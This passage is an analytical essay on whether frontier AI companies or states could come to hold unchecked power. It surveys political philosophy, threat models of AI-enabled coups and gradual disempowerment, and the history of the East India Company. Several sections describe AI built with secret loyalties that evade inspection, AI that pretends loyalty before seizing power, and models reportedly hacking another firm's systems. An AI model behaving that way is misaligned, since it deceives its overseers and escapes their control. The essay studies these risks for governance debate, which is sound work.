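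Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit's ideal contradicts itself, because a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any one of its members. Pettit replies that the people could gather enough support only for complaints against the government, so they would have no such power over individuals. His reply is less convincing for companies, because a government and a group of rival firms that could together restrain any AI developer could probably also ruin one they disliked. Adding checks can reduce domination, but the people who operate them will also have some power.

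### Good ends and proper authority

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, extends the complaint about companies holding power to how they use it. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) examines automated systems that some people use to substantially determine what others may know, what they may have and what their options are. Lazar grants that such power can do good, but he argues that the people subject to it always have a reason to object, because it threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together.

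To answer the objection fully, whoever exercises the power has to meet three standards, which Lazar summarises as "what", "how" and "who". They must use the power for justified ends. They must follow fair procedures, including treating like cases alike, giving reasons and allowing people to contest decisions. And they must have the authority to decide, which for an important institution should come from the people it serves. Good results can sometimes outweigh a failure to meet the last two standards, but they don't remove the objection.

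Lazar's example is Apple and Google's warning system for COVID-19. To protect privacy, the companies chose a design that could not help health officials trace contacts by hand. Lazar doesn't judge whether this was the right balance, but argues that democratic health authorities should have made the decision. He makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The chief executive of the company that makes it can influence bail decisions in several jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another, which no single person could previously do except through legislation or the courts. This weakens the claim that a company can supply a domain without ruling it, since a supplier's design choice may work much like a law.

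The hospital company therefore passes Lazar's test of ends, but it fails the other two if it alone decides when to withdraw the model or which patients get priority under it. Lazar argues that consulting patients would not be enough as long as the company makes the final decision. The standards apply most strongly where the stakes are high and the company is in effect governing people. A program that only tidied up doctors' notes would need much less justification.

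Competition addresses Pettit's complaint better than Lazar's. With five suppliers, a hospital could leave one it distrusted, so no supplier would control the hospital. But dividing unauthorised power among five companies doesn't make it authorised. A hospital may reasonably choose a supplier when the choice affects only its own patients. A decision about how to weigh privacy against public health in an epidemic affects everyone, including people who never chose a supplier, so spreading power among companies can't replace making that decision publicly.

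### Money and an equal say

John Rawls worried that citizens with the same political rights could have very unequal influence. He required society to guarantee what he called the *fair value* of the political liberties, meaning that people with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their wealth or class. He applied this requirement only to political liberties because room in politics is limited and people with more money can crowd others out, whereas one person's worship doesn't normally prevent another's.

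Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism partly because it leaves control of the economy, and of much political life, in few hands, even though it may help the poor. He left open whether a just society should spread private capital widely or put major productive assets under social ownership. He would accept a frontier company only if its owners' wealth gave them no greater say in government than other citizens have. Neither of his economic systems would necessarily protect the hospitals. If every citizen owned a few shares, the managers could still decide when to withdraw the model, and social ownership might give that power to the government.

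The philosopher Jan Narveson thinks Rawls worries too much about money. Narveson points out that voters influenced by wealth remain free to vote for any available candidate. Rawls can accept this, since his complaint is about unequal chances of persuading people. Pettit would add that deceiving people about their options also reduces their freedom. A company that secretly slanted its chatbot's answers before an election would wrong the people it misled, even though it forced nobody to vote for anyone.

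In *Having Too Much*, Ingrid Robeyns (2023) argues that nobody should have more money than they need to flourish fully, at least while that surplus undermines political equality or other people have urgent unmet needs. Her democratic argument is that the rich are both more able and more likely to spend money on politics, because they lose almost no well-being when they give away surplus money. A poor person who gives $100 to a campaign may go without food.

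Robeyns describes four ways money can become political power, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Donors win favours from the politicians they fund. They also help decide who can afford to stand, so some views never reach the ballot. They shape opinion by buying newspapers, hiring lobbyists and paying for think tanks. Finally, business owners can limit what a government dares to do. Robeyns gives the example of companies that threaten to move polluting factories abroad if voters choose stricter emissions rules.

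Her ceiling would stop the founders of a frontier company from using vast fortunes in politics, but it would do little for the hospitals, because the chief executive could still withdraw the model even if pension funds owned all the shares and no individual was rich. The company could also influence what people think without spending anything on campaigns. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, note that outsiders may be able to track a company's spending but will find it harder to measure how the company affects people's preferences and identities.

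Robeyns raises an objection close to Walzer's, that the real wrong is converting wealth into power, not having the wealth. Her list of routes from wealth to power suggests an answer. A legislature can ban large donations fairly easily, but it would struggle to ban research institutes or stop a company from moving abroad. If it can't block enough of the routes, it has a reason to limit wealth.

### Many holders of a dangerous capability

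Spreading power among many holders may also spread the ability to do great harm. Suppose that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that each organisation with access has a 1 per cent chance each year of misusing it or having it stolen. With *n* independent holders, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is nearly 10 per cent for ten holders and about 63 per cent for a hundred. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of holders whatever the starting figure.

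The calculation leaves out how bad each failure would be. A holder with no rivals might do more damage, because nobody else could stop it. Other holders can also help build defences, though a defence against a new virus could take far longer to develop than the virus.

Another danger is that AI companies will race each other. Madison relied on ambition to make officials resist one another, but ambition can also lead a company to release a model before it has finished testing, for fear that a competitor will release one first. A company with a long lead can wait. Competition gives hospitals a choice of suppliers, but it may also make the models they buy less reliable.

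In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects to the conclusion that a handful of private companies should therefore decide who may work on the most capable systems. Though he doesn't favour openness at all costs, he proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies, so that scientists outside them could work on these systems too.

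Dean Ball of OpenAI, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, takes a similar middle position. The company hired him to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), an essay published on the company's website in August that gives only his own views, argues for a balance of power. His main fear is that states will no longer need their people's cooperation. He borrows an image from Madison's generation to describe power that is neither all in one place nor scattered as widely as possible: a solar system, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun.

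Ball thinks the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people, or if individuals lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom. He wants collective action only for a small class of serious risks, and as little of it as possible. Outside that class, he would accept some loss of security and economic growth to preserve people's autonomy. He thinks high-stakes AI actions that affect bystanders should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that these principles are in tension. His position also suits OpenAI, which could lose business if a government took over frontier AI or if everyone had free copies of comparable models. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but he doesn't say in the essay at what point a company like OpenAI would have too much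 power.

Broad access to AI is compatible in principle with narrow limits on its use. Almost anyone may drive, but everyone must keep to the same side of the road. Pettit uses this example to explain why the liberties a state protects must be ones that everybody can exercise at the same time. Making a biological weapon is not such a liberty, so a republican in Pettit's sense can support a ban on it while opposing a monopoly over AI.

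The reply is harder to apply to the most capable models. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would free the hospitals from their supplier, since nobody could take back their copy. For the same reason, nobody could recall the model if it turned out to help people make weapons. Reading scans probably doesn't require a model that dangerous, so a country could allow wide access to less capable models and restrict only the most capable ones. But a few holders would then control the restricted models, and it would again be unclear who could check their power.

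The case for sharing decisions about a dangerous AI model is much stronger than the case for giving many holders the model itself. Several bodies could share the power to decide how a company uses the model without each having a copy. Madison's design for the United States government divides authority in a similar way. Congress pays for the army and the president commands it, so both have some control over a single force.

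### Conversion that rivals can answer

Pettit's view and Walzer's differ on the hospital example. Suppose the hospitals chose the model on medical grounds and the company has asked for nothing beyond its fee. The company has not converted its commercial success into power outside the market, so Walzer's rule against dominance gives little reason to object, unless one reads it, as Knoll does, as a rule against domination. Pettit's view gives reason to object as soon as the hospitals can no longer stop using the company's model.

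Their positions reverse when a company uses its wealth to campaign for a change in the law. By Walzer's rule, the company has probably crossed from commerce into politics, even if the campaign fails. A follower of Madison or Dahl would first ask who can oppose it. If unions, newspapers, other industries and rival AI companies can reach the same voters and legislators, the company is one of many competing for influence. Rawls and Robeyns would be less tolerant, because a contest between several rich organisations can still leave ordinary citizens without an equal say. But those who care mainly about checks can accept a company turning commercial success into political influence, provided its opponents have the means to answer it and the company can't take those means away.

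## The case that a leading AI company could overpower a state

Walzer's barriers and Madison's rivalries both depend on a court, legislature or competitor being strong enough to restrain a powerful company. Some researchers think that one AI company could pull so far ahead within a few months that nobody could restrain it.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix faults before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may soon need it to detect automated fraud, and police forces may need it to stop assassins' drones. Such protection works while the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'.

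Cotra thinks the balance could fail once AI can do AI research as well as people can. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly speeds up research, companies will make much more progress in a few months than they do today. A company slightly ahead when the acceleration began could soon have systems vastly better than anyone else's. Rival companies and public bodies would have nothing good enough to test those systems or defend against them, so people might have to rely on Claude, she writes, for protection from Claude itself.

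If the company then sold its AI to the state, the police and armed forces would depend on a single supplier whose systems they couldn't check, and those systems might obey the chief executive instead of the chain of command. If it kept the AI, it could use a vast AI workforce to design weapons that might threaten even the American military. Cotra sees a good chance that a company will gain such a lead, though she stresses that this depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research.

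*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) made a longer version of the argument a year earlier. It considers future AI that outperforms the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. A company that owned such AI could run many copies of it. By one estimate the paper cites, the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second in 2030, while estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and ten billion artificial workers. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a million workers who never slept would do as much as five million people, a quarter of everyone employed in research and development worldwide.

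Davidson and colleagues also explain how a company could protect its lead. It could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their systems. It could also keep its best models private for a while, as companies already do. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but didn't release it until June. If models improved ten times as fast, a three-month delay would conceal as much progress as companies now make in thirty months.

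### How a few months become a large gap

Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every *D* months, and one company is *L* months ahead of its rival. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of four months, it is 2^0.75, or about 1.7 times, as capable. If automated AI research cut the doubling time to 0.4 months, the same three-month lead would make it 2^7.5, or about 181 times, as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, but a tenfold acceleration is close to what Davidson considers possible. He estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after full automation would bring three years of progress.

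The gap between the leader and its rival would take time to open. Suppose that a company's progress speeds up tenfold once its AI reaches a certain level, and that the leader reaches that level three months before its rival. After one month the leader is 8 times as capable as the rival, after two months 38 times and after three months 181 times. The rival then reaches the same level and speeds up too, so the ratio stops growing. If the leader's progress hits a limit at that point, the rival matches it three months later. A company in this position would have only a few months to use its advantage or stop the rival from catching up.

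The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. But a foreign intelligence service might steal the leader's model and gain years of progress in a day. Rivals can also imitate the leader with fewer resources. Davidson and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones with relatively little computing. They list theft and imitation among the reasons the number of leading developers might grow, but they see stronger reasons for it to shrink, including the rising cost of training.

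A shortage of chips could also slow the leader. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many improvements to AI algorithms help mainly in very large models. It gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power available for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability stops rising until the company gets more chips, however many better algorithms its automated researchers find.

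Factories, robots and weapons also take time to build, however quickly an AI can design them. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack military and political leaders. For this to happen, the government would first have to watch the company acquire this industrial base and do nothing effective about it. Davidson and colleagues answer that antitrust cases often take years and that American law permits a monopoly that doesn't behave anti-competitively. But a company can't hide construction on that scale, and even ordinary data centres meet resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three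 months of 2026.

Finally, a company that is 181 times as capable is not necessarily 181 times as powerful. Its AI might excel at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but be mediocre at running a supply chain or winning over a general. In other cases a small advantage may be enough, as when an attacker who is slightly better than a network's defenders gets complete control of it. How much power a lead brings therefore depends heavily on what the company does with it, and no one has measured this for a gap as large as Cotra fears.

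### Whose orders the systems follow

A technical lead doesn't by itself give anyone control of a country. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors that could let a small group turn advanced AI into political power.

AI workers may be loyal to the head of an institution. Stead and Hobbs make a similar point about staff who can refuse orders, and Davidson and colleagues describe how the AI that replaces such staff might come to obey one person without anyone planning a coup. In their example, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some employees ask for further ethical limits, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The AI will then do things that are unethical but legal, including some that make a later seizure of power easier. In an army, a president could reasonably say that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief,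 and in a crisis nobody might specify what they should do if his orders were illegal. A plotter wouldn't need the whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Both coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene. Neither country was a mature democracy, where coups have been rare, but Davidson and colleagues attribute that rarity largely to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions, which robots would lack unless someone trained them to have it.

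AI may also have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent operator. A chief executive could tell the AI that does the company's research to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. An army that later bought the company's systems might test them thoroughly and find nothing, especially if its own AI was weaker than the AI it was testing. An ordinary sale would then give the chief executive control of weapons the army thought it commanded. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues described this deception as basic and easy to discover. They think inspectors with access to the training data might be able to detect more sophisticated versions too.

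The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use the strongest AI and everyone else has only much weaker systems. It is the factor closest to Cotra's argument, and it doesn't require the state to put any AI in its ministries or weapons. Many employees can now use their company's best models because their work requires it. Once AI does the research, a company might keep those models from its staff for security reasons and still give its executives full access. Few people would then know what the models could do, and fewer could warn anyone. Exclusive access would also help someone create the other two risk factors, for example by using the strongest AI to hide a secret loyalty from weaker systems.

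The argument about loyalty assumes that executives can control their own AI, which is far from certain. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Davidson and colleagues accept that people might attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and think the coup could succeed for a time before the AI seized power for itself. The state might therefore fall even if unreliable AI kept the company from holding on to power.

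### How much AI research AI now does

The case depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the companies have recently begun to publish evidence on this. In September 2026 Anthropic released an index that rates its research work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work it either led or collaborated closely with people. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

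The share of work done by Claude has changed very quickly, but the index doesn't measure how fast the models improve. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this problem with programming. Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but people have to review it, and their reviews have become the slowest step.

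Other measures of the speed-up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about four times. Technical workers in a broader survey by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Some evidence also suggests that AI is getting better at judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

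Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the gains are large enough to produce what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more staff or chips. Whether the feedback between better algorithms and more capable AI grows stronger with each round depends on three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

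If the product exceeds one, the process accelerates. They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient, a unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, adds about 6.5 points to the index. So for the process to accelerate, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

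Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made the company's researchers four times as productive over that period, as they estimated, each point added about 9 per cent, compounded. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If the researchers became only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, each point added about 2 to 4 per cent.

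This is the best available evidence that an explosive lead isn't opening now, but it's a rough calculation with uncertain inputs. It also averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the figure for the end of the period may be higher than 9 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which at least suggests that the company finds this work increasingly valuable. In a METR research note (2026), two of the economics paper's authors call their estimates very loose and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

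An acceleration could also start and then fade. AI might greatly improve one part of the process, such as the low-level code that runs on chips, while other parts stay the same. If that code already ran at half its maximum efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer could only double its speed. *Lossy self-improvement*, published by Interconnects, predicts that this kind of friction will get worse as a company adds more agents and chips, and will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It still predicts that AI will cause serious social disruption.

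A company could still gain a dangerous lead before AI does all the research or the feedback becomes self-sustaining. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking a substantial acceleration before full automation. In an August 2025 study, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and practised forecasters 8 per cent, that a broad measure of AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029. If capability sped up by the same factor, the three-month lead in the illustration would make a company about five times as capable as its rival, which would be a serious advantage but far less than 181 times.

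Governments might not notice an acceleration in time to respond. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on incomplete information that companies choose to release, and that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. This would help, provided the evaluators can tell the public or the government what they find and the company can't withdraw their access at will.

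### The company that ruled India

A private company has conquered states before. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) is a history of one, the British East India Company. Merchants founded it in 1599 to trade in Asia. Its royal charter gave it a monopoly on English trade with the East Indies and, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anarchy*, the right to wage war, raise an army and rule territory. It long struggled against Portuguese, Dutch and French competitors. Its rapid rise began only when the Mughal empire, which had ruled most of India, collapsed into civil strife, according to the LSE Review of Books (2020).

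Robert Clive, the Company's commander in Bengal, used force and deception to exploit that collapse. In 1765 the emperor Shah Alam gave the Company the tax revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which the reviewer Sethi describes as the empire's richest provinces. The Company had lived by trade, but it now had a government's income to spend on soldiers. It built a force of about 200,000 men, twice the size of the British army, and captured the Mughal capital, Delhi, in 1803, as Books from Scotland recounts. The politician Edmund Burke called the Company "a state in the guise of a merchant", according to History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study*. Commercial strength helped the Company gain military power, which brought it tax revenue, which paid for more military power, and each step was a conversion in the sense used here.

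The Company had influence in London too. Several members of Parliament owned its shares, and The Quint reports Dalrymple's view that Parliament repeatedly ignored evidence of its abuses. But ruling Bengal did not make the Company secure. In 1770 a famine that its policies had made worse killed millions there, and two years later the Company was close to bankruptcy. The Bank of England and the government rescued it, and its directors had to answer to a select committee. *William Dalrymple has nailed the East India Company for what it was* (Sattin, 2019) lists the accusations, which included embezzlement and bribery, with £210 million of "presents" over eight years (evidently in modern money). The Company still ruled much of India for another 86 years. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and in 1858, after a brutal war, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown.

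This history shows that a company can acquire an army and a tax base through steps its home government permits. It is weaker evidence that an AI company could overpower the United States. The Company defeated states in a divided India, but the British state had given it the right to fight and could still rescue it, investigate it and finally take it over. A closer modern parallel would be an American AI company that came to dominate a weak foreign government with Washington's approval.

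The Company's rise was also slow and required many people. Its main conquests took almost half a century, which gave Parliament time to hold inquiries and change the law, though it acted slowly. The leading company in Cotra's argument might need only months. The Company lost India after its own soldiers turned against it. A company whose soldiers were machines trained to obey its chief executive would have much less reason to fear a mutiny, as long as the training worked.

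## The case that the state will prevail, and that the danger lies there

Parliament eventually took over the East India Company, and some writers expect governments to take similar control of AI companies, but much sooner. Their argument starts from the sociologist Max Weber's idea that a state claims a *monopoly on force*, the sole right to use violence or permit others to use it. A government that let a company build weapons as strong as its own would be giving up that claim.

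In *Locked Down* (2026), Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that states have kept the monopoly by absorbing every technology that threatened it. Early nation states replaced warlords and armed aristocrats with professional armies and police. Later ones took control of tanks, missiles and supercomputers. Leicht thinks states will take control of frontier AI too, because some models can already attack critical infrastructure and open-weight models with similar abilities will eventually run on ordinary computers.

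Leicht expects officials to tighten control one objection at a time, starting with open-weight models, because anyone can train the safeguards out of them. Officials can then object that a rival might copy a closed model by querying it many times, that a paying customer might get round its safeguards, or that a spy might steal it from a data centre. Companies can only answer that such things are unlikely or would take a while, and he doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician.

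Governments have sometimes failed to contain a technology. The printing press spread because no political authority was strong enough to stop it, and modern states failed to lock down encryption in the "Crypto Wars". Leicht thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, scarce chips and nervous investors. He also thinks a government's control could last, because it could use the best models to watch for anyone trying to catch up. This seems the weakest step in his argument, since Washington can't inspect every data centre in China and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

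Leicht once doubted that the United States would move in this direction at all. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he noted that President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely as a civilian project. He now treats government control as inevitable. His change of mind is a reason to be cautious about any confident forecast on this question, including his current one.

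He expects the state to win but doesn't trust it to use the victory well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the state should win. In a June 2024 interview quoted by the newsletter *Control Plane*, he said that intelligence agencies at the very least "need to run security" for AI companies, and he predicted a joint venture between them and the government. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the head of Microsoft could already order his engineers to find flaws in Windows and use them to break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied that the government would shut the company down.

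Lazar asks who has the authority to decide, and on that question there is a reason to share Aschenbrenner's preference, since voters choose a government and can remove it. Aschenbrenner's reply to Patel is weaker because it assumes that the government would find out in time and still have forces that obeyed it. Cotra and Davidson fear that neither would be true.

### The government's levers in American law

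Federal agencies can bar a company from federal contracts for misconduct, usually for up to three years. They can also exclude a supplier whose products they consider a security risk, the kind of label the Pentagon gave Anthropic. A ban can affect private business too. When Congress barred agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei in 2018, it also forbade them to sign contracts with firms that used that equipment. An AI company that could survive losing its government customers might not survive also losing every business that sells to the government.

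The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The government pays, and the act protects the company from claims by customers whose deliveries it has to delay, but wilful refusal is a crime. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so a court might have to decide whether a model without its usual safeguards is a new product. The act also lets the government demand information, and in 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report on the training of their most powerful models. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

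Export controls can close foreign markets, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export, so a strict rule could stop a company's own researchers from working on its models. The act also requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes two concerns behind a directive that Washington issued three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5. One was about "emerging and foundational technologies", and the other was about a perceived flaw that might let adversaries get round the model's safeguards. Export controls generally don't cover software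 that a developer has already published, so they are much weaker against open-weight models.

A president's order can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Officials can classify what a company learns while working on a secret contract, but they can't simply declare its commercial model secret. Congress could change this with a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it. A similar law for AI would give the government great power over private research. Secrecy already affects the rules that companies have to follow. RUSI describes an executive order that gives the government a "voluntary" first look, before release, at models that meet a classified threshold. Leicht adds that the administration refused to publish its long-awaited framework for access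 to frontier models.

The government can also become a part-owner. It has no general power to demand shares, but it can bargain for them. In 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had already promised. It also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it a veto over some decisions, as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the company. Ownership may constrain the government as much as the company. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) conclude that AI billionaires are open to handing some of their stock to the public because they expect each dollar they give up to bring back more in favourable policy, as the government will want to protect its investment. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the industry's energy use and build publicly owned AI. Leicht also thinks that offering the government equity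 or golden shares would backfire, according to ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*.

Outright nationalisation would probably need an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress's authorisation. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay the owners fairly. The government would then have the models and data centres, but it couldn't force the engineers to stay.

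Officials may seldom need to go this far. Leicht describes developers who comply with requests that have no legal basis, partly because they fear what the administration might do otherwise and partly because their own products alarm them. The government also depends on the companies, for its strategic lead and for the stock market, and destroying the country's best AI company would help rivals abroad. The levers are therefore better suited to changing what a company does than to eliminating it, and they leave the company's capabilities available to the government.

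### Rulers who need fewer people

A government that can direct frontier AI companies might also become less dependent on its own citizens. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. He argues that if machines could supply a ruler's force and data centres could supply his revenue, the people might have little left to bargain with, even if they still voted.

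In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this could happen. They distinguish two ways in which people keep an institution working for them. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, and they do it without trying when the institution needs their labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way may matter more, though people rarely notice it because it has always been there.

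States have depended on people for money, security and law. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated, productive citizens helped move South Korea and Taiwan from autocracy to democracy within two generations. Security forces can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Officials and judges can use mercy and common sense when they apply general rules to particular people.

AI could weaken all of these constraints at once. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance could detect a protest before it began, and automated units would be less likely than conscripts to refuse to fire on the protesters. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to understand their rights.

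Kulveit and colleagues think governments would adopt such systems even without bad intentions. A country that kept people in charge of its defence and planning might fall behind one that didn't, and an automated civil service would be cheaper and less corrupt. Rulers would also like officials who never build their own power base. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from 80,000 Hours, describes the deliberate version, in which leaders, elected or not, use AI surveillance and policing to subdue the opposition.

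Gradual disempowerment could happen without a dictator taking charge. Ministers might keep their titles while relying on AI systems to determine which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that neither citizens nor politicians would really control major decisions. Their warning differs from the fear of a coup, which would give at least one person the power he sought.

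### How losses in one domain spread to others

People influence the economy for much the same reason they influence the state. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so businesses need people as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, households would have less to spend unless someone redistributed the profits, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

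On this account, culture also depends on people, because beliefs and customs survive only if people pass them on. A belief that ruins the communities holding it therefore tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, select and spread ideas could remove that limit by keeping harmful beliefs in circulation. They could also test many versions of a message to find which best exploits people's weaknesses.

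Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these domains can spread harm as well as restrain it. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise use its gains to weaken labour rules and make automation popular, and then earn more from both.

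Efforts to fix one domain can also make people more dependent on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but it gives the government economic leverage over citizens, who need its payments to live and whose taxes it no longer needs. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect the public from manipulation, it gains influence over the opinions voters use to judge it. Giving voters more power over the government would not fully solve this, because voters manipulated by AI could use that power badly.

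This is a serious objection to Walzer and Madison, who both rely on some institutions to restrain others. It shows that restraint can fail, though not that it usually will. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising, despite the industry's money. A person with a guaranteed income may also have more time and freedom to oppose the government than one who fears losing a job, as long as officials can't stop the payments to punish dissent.

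The theory also assumes that AI keeps improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and identifies this as an assumption they share. People who are losing their jobs or their say in government might strike, elect opponents of automation or block data centres while they still have the power to do so, and some of this could slow the process.

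### What would have to be automated

A ruler who wanted to govern without popular consent would need only enough obedient machines to defeat or deter the people who refused to obey, not enough to replace every soldier. Unless machines also repaired the drones, supplied their power and made their chips, the technicians who did this work could disable the force, much as soldiers can mutiny. But a ruler might find it easier to pay or threaten a few thousand technicians than a million soldiers, so the technicians offer less protection than an army drawn from the whole population.

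The state would probably take longer to replace workers as a source of revenue. Personal income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in fiscal 2024, while corporate income tax supplied about a tenth. For taxes on AI profits to make up the difference, those profits would have to grow enormously, and the government would have to be able to tax them. The government would then depend on the few companies that paid most of its revenue. A president who no longer needed wage earners' consent might still need the cooperation of those companies' chief executives, unless he had already taken control of the companies.

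Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about taxes with the example of *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income and often listen less to their citizens. But Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also expects existing democracies to continue for at least a while, though it accepts that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for countries to serve their citizens. The danger is greater where citizens have never had much power over the state.

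Even if AI replaced the officials who might delay or leak an illegal plan, formal checks would remain. In the United States, Congress would still control spending, courts could still rule against the president, and the 50 states would still run elections and employ their own police. But these checks depend on people to carry them out. When a judge orders a prisoner's release, for example, guards have to open the door. If the guards are machines under the president's control, the ruling may become what Madison called a "parchment barrier". The strength of the formal checks would then depend on whether the machines obeyed the law or the president, and on who could inspect and change their instructions.

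### One estimate of the danger

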